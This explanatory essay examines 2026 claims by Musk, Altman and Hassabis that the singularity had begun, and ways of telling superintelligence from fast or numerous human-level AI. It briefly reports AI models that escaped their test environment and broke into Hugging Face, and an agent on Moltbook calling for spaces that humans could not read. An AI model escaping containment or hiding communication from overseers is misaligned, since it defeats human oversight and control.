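Elon Musk was the first of the three to announce the singularity. LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January that he had told the Moonshots podcast "we have entered the technological singularity". He pointed to exponential growth in AI, driven by better algorithms, chips and data. He called the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", the boundary around a black hole. Electrek (2026) also quotes him calling 2026 "the year of the Singularity".

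On 31 January, Musk said of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another, "Just the very early stages of the singularity". One agent there had called for private spaces where humans could not read what agents wrote. But Ma (2026) points out in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that people may have written or prompted some of the most sensational posts.

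Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious. "We're at the foothills of the singularity," he said on 19 May at the end of Google's annual developer conference. In an interview with Albergotti (2026), *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he explained that AI agents were becoming useful, coding was "starting to work properly", and AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. By "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in".

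Sam Altman said "we're now, like, in the singularity" on an episode of the podcast Relentless released on 25 July. He called it the moment that he and his colleagues used to discuss, not very seriously, at lunch, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Journalists connected the remark with the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed days earlier, but Altman doesn't mention the break-in in any of the remarks that ABC News quotes. Musk did connect the singularity with the break-in. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he wrote "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about recent advances that included the break-in.

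Musk went further on 22 November, writing that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to a news item reposted on a web forum (srmanuel, 2026, *Welcome to the Singularity*). The same day, he welcomed readers to the singularity because of a claim that Tesla's new driving software was 25 times safer.

Two weeks later, in a podcast released on 6 December, Altman put the singularity in the future, agreeing with people in San Francisco who think that we are "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he pointed to the next generation of models. Given enough computing power, he expected them to invent things that had been impossible to invent, from new chips to space elevators. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also mentioned start-ups in which two or three founders direct a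 huge fleet of AI agents.

### Did anyone state a criterion?

None of the three gave a condition that other people could check. Musk's January description, in which AI surpasses human intelligence, comes closest, but it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. His comparison with an event horizon is even a reason to doubt that people would know the singularity when they saw it, because according to standard physics, someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the boundary. People can't see at the time that a point is irreversible, because that depends on whether anyone can go back later.

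Hassabis's explanation is circular. If the singularity is the era we are in, we are in it regardless of what AI can do. But "foothills" suggests that most of it lies ahead.

ABC News describes the singularity that Altman announced as the point at which AI can improve itself. By that standard, his announcement was premature. Shortly afterwards, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computers. In December, Altman himself described full self-improvement as a button that nobody had yet pushed.

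His remarks about impossible inventions could become a criterion if someone listed the inventions in advance. But his examples include "amazing new video games", which are unlikely to mark a turning point in history.

Brian Jackson, a research director at the firm Info-Tech, was among the more specific doubters. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity would require people to lose control of an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped their test environment, but they were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Even people who reject Jackson's conditions can check whether they have been met. But people can agree on a test and still disagree about the result. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes two South African experts who "agree on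 the test, not the verdict".

### What people can recognise without a definition

People often judge reliably without a definition. Native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks. Most people recognise a friend's voice on the phone, though they could not describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out.

The law also relies on such judgement. Warren observed in his Jacobellis dissent that courts deal with "negligence" fairly efficiently although nobody has defined it except in very general terms. The legal scholar Oldfather describes a group of judges who believe that "inarticulable concepts" can properly be part of the law, and calls Stewart's phrase the most famous expression of their view. Wright (2006) treats the phrase as an example of judicial intuition and warns against assuming that intuitions are "nonrational". A judge may have good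 grounds for a verdict without being able to put them into words.

Superintelligence should in one respect be easier to recognise than obscenity, because most definitions require it to far outperform people. If a machine cured most diseases within a month and outperformed people by as much in every other field, people would call it superintelligent without consulting a definition.

How useful the test is depends on how superintelligence arrives. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Kurzweil's singularity, an unmistakable break, with the one in Altman's 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, where change is gradual and each new ability soon becomes routine. Nearly everyone would agree about an unmistakable break, but during a gradual change people could take each new ability as a sign that the singularity has begun, and argue for years about which one was decisive. Most cases would then be marginal,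 as Brennan found with obscenity.

### When such judgement deserves trust

Judgement without a criterion deserves trust when independent judges agree, their verdicts are stable, and they discover and correct their errors. For example, a dermatologist may identify a rash at a glance and be unable to explain how. Patients still have good reason to trust her if other dermatologists who examine the rash separately reach the same diagnosis, if she would give the same answer next week, and if she can learn from biopsies when she is wrong.

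Agreement among judges is weak evidence unless they decide independently. If five judges each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and decide separately, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. And if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of independent judges will be right only about 32% of the time. Agreement is therefore reassuring only if the individual judges are better than chance, and the best way to find out is to check their past verdicts.

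Musk, Altman and Hassabis did not agree with each other. On 22 November Musk thought that superintelligence had already arrived, and on 6 December Altman thought that the singularity had yet to begin. They were leading competing companies, which might have made them sceptical of each other's claims. But they disagreed even though all of them stood to benefit if investors believed that AI was about to transform the world, and even though Musk made several of his declarations in reply to other people's posts. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic and has a similar interest, prefers to speak of "the AI exponential", according to Axios.

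Outsiders mostly disagreed with Musk and Altman. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed the Hugging Face break-in on poor network security. He accepted that AI companies increasingly use AI to improve AI, but pointed out that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he said Musk and the AI companies were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". Marcus called the idea that AI had passed this point "laughable", but he has criticised the industry for years, so his verdict was as predictable as Musk's. We can learn little about the machines from verdicts that follow people's earlier positions this closely.

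**Stability.** If AI keeps getting more capable, a judge with a fixed standard can change the verdict only from "not yet" to "now". Altman went the other way, from "in the singularity" in July to "on the eve" of it in December, although AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics in between. Perhaps he was speaking loosely about a gradual change that both phrases seemed to fit. In that case, a listener can't tell from either phrase whether the singularity has begun.

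Mollick used the word "jagged" for o3 in April 2025 and again for Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026, although Fable 5.2 is far more capable. Without a stated criterion, it is hard to tell whether "jagged AGI" covers a very wide range of ability or his standard rose as the models improved.

Electrek reports that Musk predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. Because the first prediction had a date, everyone could see that it was wrong. His statement "We have entered the Singularity" can't be checked this way, because he didn't say what would show it to be false. Altman's change of verdict could have been a correction, but neither Stanciuc nor Sanders reports that he withdrew or explained his earlier statement.

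The Supreme Court did better on this point. Justice Brennan helped write an obscenity test in 1966, and after seeing it and its rivals applied for years, he publicly gave it up and explained why. The 2026 declarations met none of the three conditions, so they are not good evidence that the singularity has begun, though this doesn't show that it hasn't.

### Gullibility and hindsight

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, of the University of Sussex, has a more basic objection to relying on human impressions. A machine passes the test Alan Turing described in 1950 if it convinces a person, through typed conversation, that it is human. Seth told Live Science that this is "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". What it takes to convince people changes as they get used to machines, and typed text gives only a limited view of intelligence.

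The objection applies even more strongly to superintelligence. A judge in a Turing test has met many humans and knows roughly what to expect from one, but nobody has met a superintelligence. Cowen's procedure also relied on typed answers, and being impressed by a conversation is different from seeing results. Whether a disease has disappeared doesn't depend on how gullible the observers are, so the retort is more credible if "see" means seeing results of this kind.

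Seth also distrusts the feeling of being at a turning point. Suppose some measure of AI's ability doubles every year. At 8, it has risen by 4 over the past year and will rise by 8 over the next. At 1,024, it has risen by 512 and will rise by 1,024. The coming gain is twice the last one in both years, so the curve looks the same in proportion to its current height. As Seth puts it, the curve always looks "impossibly steep" ahead and "irrelevantly flat" behind. Musk's January appeal to exponential growth is therefore poor evidence that 2026 was special. A shrinking doubling time would be better evidence, but detecting one requires measurement.

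Seth concludes that people can identify the singularity only in hindsight. This makes sense if the singularity is a point after which people can no longer predict or control events, since only later events can show whether the loss of control is permanent. People inside the AI companies may not recognize it any sooner than anyone else. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the event that sets off the singularity "will likely be unexpected", perhaps even to the researchers involved.

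Superintelligence, however, is a level of ability, so people may be able to recognise phase two when it arrives. They could notice that a machine far surpasses every expert before they know how it will affect human history.

Seth also rejected the claims of 2026 without needing hindsight. He requires the singularity to "be good at everything and change everything", and he finds current AI strong at coding and mathematical proofs but weak at common sense and acting in the real world.

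### Was Eliot right about the retort?

Eliot asked how people could tell a superintelligence from a human-level AI that only seems superintelligent. "I'll know it when I see it" doesn't answer this, because he was asking what to do when appearances mislead. He was right that the retort contributes little to the discussion, and the declarations of 2026 support him.

He dropped the subject too quickly, though, because human judgement can be better organised. Several people can examine the same work without conferring or knowing who produced it, and record their verdicts for others to check. They can also judge individual pieces of work rather than intelligence as a whole. The Remote Labor Index relies on evaluators who decide whether a client would accept a piece of work, and the bet between Marcus and Brundage leaves the verdict to a panel. Both still depend on human judgement, but the judges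 are told what to look for.

An informal test will become less acceptable if governments start to regulate superintelligence. Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and Altman wants governments to impose such a limit. Brennan objected to vague obscenity laws because booksellers could not know in advance whether they were breaking them. If regulators had no better test than "I know it when I see it", an AI company might likewise learn that a system was too intelligent only after building it.

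## How could people tell superintelligence from fast or numerous human-level AI?

Eliot worried that a human-level machine might merely "seem super-intelligent from our perspective". The mistake is easy to make with software, because a computer can run the same program very fast or in thousands of copies. A law firm that receives a year's worth of research overnight can't tell from that alone whether one brilliant mind or a thousand ordinary ones did the work. In chess and mathematics, people can confirm that a machine achieves things they could not, but finding out whether it thinks better or just does more thinking is much harder. In fields where nobody can check the answers, people may not even be able to confirm the achievement.

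### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on the relevant chapter, describes them as follows:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It is best at work that can be split into parts, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better.
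- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, though it need not be faster or better at the things they can do.

The post compares them with the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

Human-level AI on a fast enough computer would be a speed superintelligence, and enough copies working together could be a collective one. The same program could therefore count as phase one on a single machine and phase two in a large data centre. Eliot's case for phase one relied on people making many copies of the AI, so his phase one could already include what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence.

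Phase two could begin without anyone improving the AI. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold every year. At that rate, an organisation with a constant budget could run about a thousand times as many copies after five years. Under Leo and Pablo's definition in *Collective superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry based on Bostrom's book, the copies would qualify only if the whole system vastly outstripped every current one "across many very general domains".

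Vinge made a similar distinction in his 1993 essay. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoners would surely find a way out over years of their own time. Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster, and he used a dog's mind to explain the difference: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from considering strong superhumanity. But he still called fast thinking a form of superintelligence, so a very fast human-level AI might satisfy even someone who insists on superhumanity.

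Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, because an AGI could take any of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. He distinguishes AGI from human-level AI. His AGI can learn anything that any agent can learn, whereas a machine with human limits, like most people, would be unable to multiply 317 by 913 in its head. Eliot's phase one requires only human intelligence, so this definition doesn't change it. But someone who says "AGI" when announcing phase one could, by Yampolskiy's definition, be announcing phase two.

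Observers can tell a fast system from a numerous one by giving it work in which each step depends on the one before. Someone who thinks ten times faster will find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together will find it only a little sooner than one. Quality is harder to detect, because numbers can imitate it. If each of *n* agents tries a problem independently and has a chance *p* of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is

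1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Chance that one agent succeeds | 1 agent | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A team of 10,000 agents does as well here as a team of 100 agents who are each a hundred times more likely to succeed, so someone who sees only the solution can't tell which team produced it. Real agents share ideas, so the figures would differ in practice, but adding agents helps only if each has some chance of success to begin with, and Vinge's dog has none.

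Confirming that a machine is a quality superintelligence would require showing that it can do something ordinary minds could not, however many of them tried and however long they took. Taken literally, this is impossible, because a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber can carry out the steps of any computer program, as Alan Turing pointed out. A patient enough clerk could therefore work through a superintelligent program by hand without understanding it. The standard has to be what people cannot do in practice. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast people process information and showing that even 120 years would be too short to learn a task. This test is workable, but it defines a difference in quality as a difference in speed.

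His better examples come from perception. Programs can predict a person's sex, age and smoking status from a photograph of the retina, which people cannot see there. These programs show that machines can have abilities people lack, but they are not superintelligent, because each does only one thing.

### Better thinking or more of it?

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 is a good test case because OpenAI published figures for the effort involved. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. The AI proved that it can, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

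OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how people and agents divided the work. The researchers assigned some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it does not. When about 100 agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, the researchers judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target. They moved agents from other problems, showed them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to share useful insights between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

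At most, that is 10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. The true total is probably lower, since some agents joined late.

But an agent produces far more in an hour than a person does. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 148,000 tokens per agent per hour. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, each agent wrote as much text as a novel every hour. A person thinking at the pace of ordinary speech, 150 words a minute, would need about 5,400 working years to match the whole output. Neither conversion is reliable, because much of what the agents wrote may have been repetition or dead ends, but both show that the agents were fast as well as numerous.

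The DeepMind bar for superintelligence compares a machine with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. That is at least 200 million hours of human work (10,000 experts × 10 years × 2,000 hours a year), or about 227 times the agent-hours in OpenAI's run. The bar specifies how much human work a machine has to outdo, not how much work it has to do itself, so the gap doesn't mean that the run fell short. If 200 million expert hours would not have solved the problem, the agents achieved more with far less work, which would be strong evidence of better thinking. If 440 years of coordinated expert work would have been enough, OpenAI may simply have compressed that much work into four days.

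People had brought the solution close. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's agents relied heavily on a strategy by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two had stacked infinitely many well-behaved solutions into a "cascade" that breaks down, but they still needed a way to keep the combined outside force smooth. A post on Terence Tao's blog, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, noted shortly before OpenAI's announcement that mathematicians now widely expected this to be possible. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already used AI models to prove a similar result for the Euler equations. So people working with weaker AI might well have solved the problem before long.

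The Euler result from OpenAI's agents is better evidence of quality. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours, or roughly 5,000 agent-hours, which is about two and a half working years for one person. Specialists must have spent far more time than that on the question, so the number of agents alone doesn't explain the result well. Speed may explain part of the result, and the agents again had earlier human work to build on.

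OpenAI could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. It could give 10,000 copies of its older model GPT-6 Astra the same 88 hours, or give 100 copies of the new model the Navier–Stokes problem. It reports neither experiment. The actual run combined a more capable model than Astra with an enormous team, and the researchers switched to a further trained version of the model during the run.

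A later release suggests that huge teams are often unnecessary. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A single prompt can still set off a great deal of computation, so this is stronger evidence against the need for elaborate teamwork than against the need for speed.

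### Contests

A spectator who knows the rules of chess can see who won a game without understanding the moves. This makes contests one of the best ways for a weaker judge to compare stronger players. Chess players receive Elo ratings, which predict a player's average score when a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For an engine playing a human, the expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>human</sub> − *R*<sub>engine</sub>) / 400</sup>)

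where the *R*s are the ratings. The best human players have ratings of around 2,850, and leading engines have around 3,600 on lists of computer ratings. The difference of 750 points gives the engine an expected score of 0.987. In a match of 100 games, the human would get little more than one point, for example from two or three draws.

This figure is less precise than it looks, because engines get their ratings mainly by playing other engines and people by playing other people. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. Comparing the two lists requires games between engines and people. The engine would still be far ahead if its rating were off by 200 points on the human scale, with an expected score of 0.96 if the rating were too high and 0.996 if it were too low.

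Elo ratings also measure leads beyond the human range. An engine that scores 76% against another is about 200 Elo points stronger, even if no human can follow their games. People can add up such gaps to measure a machine's lead at chess, which they can't do for most work. They can also test whether speed explains the lead by giving the engine less time. If it still beats the world champion when it can examine only a few hundred positions per move, it must be evaluating those positions well.

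However, a high rating is an average over the opponents a system has met. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks what we should say about a chess computer that defeats a world champion but loses to an amateur. Something similar has happened in the board game Go, where researchers found simple strategies that beat programs far stronger than any human. A machine might likewise look superintelligent until someone finds its weakness.

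Most work isn't a contest, so judges have to use tests instead. Burden warns that a percentage score means little unless one knows how hard the questions were, and that two systems that both score 99% may differ greatly in ability. He prefers to measure what a system can handle, such as the largest maze it can reliably solve. This could help distinguish a more capable system from a larger number of copies. If a thousand copies solve more mazes than one copy but no larger ones, the extra copies have increased the system's output without increasing its ability.

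### Answers that are easy to check

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. Solutions to many mathematical problems are likewise easier to check than to find, and computer-checked proofs extend this to very long arguments. In the programming language Lean, a proof consists of steps so small that a program can verify each one. This checking requires no understanding of the proof and far less intelligence than finding it. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate the Navier–Stokes solution into Lean and verify it.

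As Quanta Magazine points out, people must still make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. A proof of the wrong statement can pass every automatic check. People also can't always learn from a correct proof. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read".

Errors are easier to miss in proofs that have no machine-checkable version. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026).

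*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that in total from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a year. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not merely good at finding counterexamples.

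This pace is 16 times the previous annual record and more than 64 times the earlier average. If progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers, a field 64 times its usual size could have done the same without anyone thinking better, and AI companies can run that many agents. But it may not. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much. If the commenter is right that adding scientists does almost nothing, the number of agents could not explain the results of 2026, and AI must be doing something better.

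Other participants doubted this. One thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and a graphene researcher said that each new experiment in the field had to be far more complicated than the last. On this view, large numbers of scientists do help, but the problems keep getting harder. However, the famous open problems of 2026 were hardly easy, since many people had tried them. AI's speed in solving them is therefore some evidence of better thinking, but it doesn't show how much of the progress came from better thinking and how much from a greater amount of it.

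### Questioning a stronger system

In an interactive proof, a limited checker tests a stronger prover by asking it unpredictable questions. For example, a colour-blind judge has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks the friend whether she swapped them. If the balls really were identical, the friend could only guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so 20 correct answers give the judge strong evidence that the friend can see a difference she can't.

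The same approach would work for the programs that identify a person's sex from retinal photographs. A judge who can't see the difference could shuffle the photographs, ask the program for each person's sex, and compare its answers with medical records.

Computer scientists have developed this idea since the 1980s. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a checker with limited time and a source of random numbers can, by questioning a prover, verify any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if settling it alone would take the checker far too long. These include claims about whether the first player can force a win in many board games. The checker chooses its questions so that a prover who starts with a false claim almost certainly has to keep making false claims until one is simple enough for the checker to catch.

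These proofs have two limitations as tests of superintelligence. They require an exact mathematical claim, so a checker can't use them to find out whether a tax reform is wise. They also usually establish that the claim is true without showing how the prover reached it, so a prover that tried every possible game by brute force would pass as easily as one with a deep understanding of strategy.

### Looking for contradictions

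Judges who can't tell whether an answer is right can still check whether it is consistent with the system's other answers. For instance, a team's chance of winning a football tournament can't be greater than its chance of surviving the group stage. If an AI forecaster rates winning as more likely, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the judges can't tell which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this method to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring the board in a position without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win. Yet the engine's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In a position from a master-level game,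 the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% after that move was played.

Giving the engine eight times as much search made it more consistent, but reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Deliberately searching for contradictions uncovered up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on questions whose right answers are hard to establish. GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, was sometimes more willing to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes. People can see that this is wrong without knowing the ideal bail decision.

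Consistency checks can't confirm that a system is superhuman, however. A program that called every chess position a draw would pass all the board checks and be useless. Failing the checks doesn't rule out superhuman ability either, since Leela failed them and would still beat the world champion. The checks are better for finding out when not to trust a system than for deciding which phase it belongs to.

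### Is the question undecidable?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues from Rice's theorem that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". Under this mathematical theorem, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

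Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, emphasises that the theorem concerns a procedure for every program. It doesn't prevent anyone from showing that one particular program has the property. Similarly, the halting problem has no general solution, but someone can still run a particular program and watch it finish. People who want to know whether a certain AI is superintelligent don't need a method that works for every possible program.

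Fox also doubts that Rice's theorem applies to intelligence. The theorem covers only properties that depend on which output a program gives for each input, regardless of how the program works or how long it takes. But if ChatGPT had needed a year to answer each question, people would probably have thought it less intelligent. Fox therefore conjectures that intelligence depends partly on time. If so, the theorem doesn't settle whether a general procedure could exist, and the question "remains unproven" either way.

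A speed superintelligence is a human-level AI that runs much faster. It gives the same answers to the same questions as the slower version, so a definition that ignores time has to put both in the same phase. Anyone who counts the faster version as superintelligent agrees with Fox that time is part of intelligence.

Even if a general procedure were impossible, judges could still test a particular machine, much as examiners give driving tests. Passing a driving test is good evidence that someone can drive, though it doesn't prove that they will never crash.

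### Where nobody can check the answer

People can't judge most of a chess engine's moves, but they can see whether it wins. Government policy seldom produces such a clear result. A country can't adopt two budgets at once and compare them, and by the time the effects of one are visible, much else has changed. In legal decisions, as Fluri and colleagues note, jailing a suspect makes it impossible to check the prediction that the suspect would commit another crime if released. People may also disagree about which decision was right because they disagree about what is fair.

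Strategic decisions produce results slowly, and those results depend a lot on luck. Suppose experienced strategists' decisions turn out well 50% of the time and a machine's turn out well 60% of the time. Judges would need about 200 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A company might make that many advertising decisions within a year, but no government makes that many comparable decisions about war.

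Research judgement has the same problem. Lean can verify a theorem but can't determine whether it was worth proving, and a good choice of research topic may take years to produce results. In Epoch AI's tests of real work, models did worse at tasks that called for judgement than at clearly defined ones. In the Navier–Stokes project, OpenAI's researchers chose the problem and decided when to concentrate on it, so the agents' success is weak evidence of whether they would have made those choices equally well.

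Speed and numbers are also most likely to impress people in these fields. Within an hour, thousands of human-level agents could give a minister a detailed plan, answers to every objection and a comparison with similar policies in fifty countries. No human staff could do that, so the plan might well look like the work of a superior mind. But if all the agents share a mistaken assumption about how voters or markets will react, the extra work will only make the mistake more persuasive.

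People could also make the opposite error and fail to recognize superintelligence. A plan better than anything a human could devise might look foolish to its judges, as a strong chess move can look like a blunder to a beginner. The judges might also have to wait much longer than the beginner, who sees the result within an hour.

The minister could ask the machine for dated predictions, such as what unemployment will be in a year if the government adopts the plan. A long record of accurate predictions would be a good reason to take its advice more seriously. But it wouldn't show that the machine had chosen the best plan, because nobody would see how the rejected plans would have turned out.

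## Would phase two follow phase one, and how soon?

Dating the two phases separately is useful only if they begin at noticeably different times. Eliot doesn't say how long phase one would last, and other people's forecasts range from months to decades. There are four possibilities:

- AI reaches human level, and superintelligence follows years or decades later.
- Superintelligence follows within months.
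- The phases overlap, because AI far surpasses people at some tasks before it matches them at others.
- Superintelligence never arrives.

Overlap can occur whether the gap is long or short, and the AI of late 2026 already shows signs of it.

### A gap of years or decades

The best-known example of a long gap is Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, 16 years later. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. A machine could meet most definitions of superintelligence long before that, so by those definitions his forecast implies a gap of much less than 16 years.

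In a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts to assume that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The experts then estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within 30 years. The median estimates were 10% and 75%. Among the most-cited AI researchers, they were 5% and 50%. Most of the experts therefore thought a gap of two years or less was unlikely, but they answered a decade before AI began to do a significant share of AI research.

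The philosopher David Chalmers set out an argument for why one phase should lead to the next in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. AI+ covers the intermediate case that Eliot's two phases leave out. The argument runs:

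1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers took "before long" and "before too long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each step beyond human level could therefore take decades and still fit his claim. Every line of his argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create more intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. A government ban on superintelligence would count as a defeater, so it wouldn't refute the argument.

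To support the second premise, Chalmers distinguished methods of creating intelligence that people can extend from methods that they can't. Having a child produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the process to produce a far more intelligent child. Machine learning seems extendible, because developers who used it to reach human level could probably improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Like Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, the third premise relies on the idea that a more intelligent system is also better at designing intelligent systems.

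Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, questions whether developers would improve the learning algorithm soon after reaching human level, since progress on such algorithms has been neither quick nor easy. He also argues that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. People can learn to play chess, for example, but find it much harder to improve their ability to learn. In a related objection, the philosopher David Thorstad accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with the ability to design things, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his work.

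Walsh supported his case by observing that deep-learning algorithms had not improved themselves, which is no longer entirely true. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has since found better circuits for computer chips and faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. The distinction between doing a task well and improving AI still matters, because a system that proves famous theorems may be a mediocre AI researcher.

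Even if Chalmers is right, how long the gap lasts depends on how much each generation of AI improves on the last and how long each one takes to build. Suppose we measure intelligence on a scale where human-level AI scores 1, and the next generation takes a year to build.

| Assumption | Level after 8 generations | Level after 25 generations | Time to reach level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each generation is 10% better and takes a year | 2.1 | 10.8 | 25 years |
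| Each generation is 10% better and builds its successor 10% faster | 2.1 | 10.8 | 10 years |
| The first gain is 0.5, and each later gain is half the one before | 2.0 | 2.0 | Never |

The last row is Walsh's example of diminishing returns, in which AI can improve itself forever without exceeding twice its original level. The middle row describes a process that accelerates but still takes ten years, so someone who expects AI to speed up its own development may still expect a long gap between the two phases. The same process would take ten months if the first generation took a month instead of a year.

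### Four routes beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which AI could get from the level of a median human to superintelligence. Developers could follow several of them at once:

- **Scaling.** They train larger models on more data and use more computing power.
- **New methods.** Researchers find a better design or training procedure than today's.
- **Groups.** Many human-level AIs divide up the work and together outperform large human organisations.
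- **Recursive improvement.** AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further.

The gap between the phases could be very short if a group of human-level AIs can count as superintelligent, because it would end once someone could afford to run enough copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which takes better algorithms into account, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from better algorithms, then round down. A company that could run 1,000 human-level AIs when phase one began could run a million three years later, if this growth continued and all of it went into running more copies. Whether a million copies would be superintelligent depends on how much of the world's work they could usefully divide up.

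The arrival of new methods is much harder to predict than progress from scaling, the only route where forecasters can extrapolate from past data. Even with scaling, nobody knows exactly how more computing power will translate into new abilities.

Recursive improvement can happen without an AI rewriting its own code. Genewein and colleagues also include AI that produces better training data for its successors, and groups of AIs that specialise and use the effort they save to grow. The game-playing program AlphaZero kept the same basic design and improved through data alone, by repeatedly playing against itself and learning from the games.

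They also list seven bottlenecks that could slow or stop progress:

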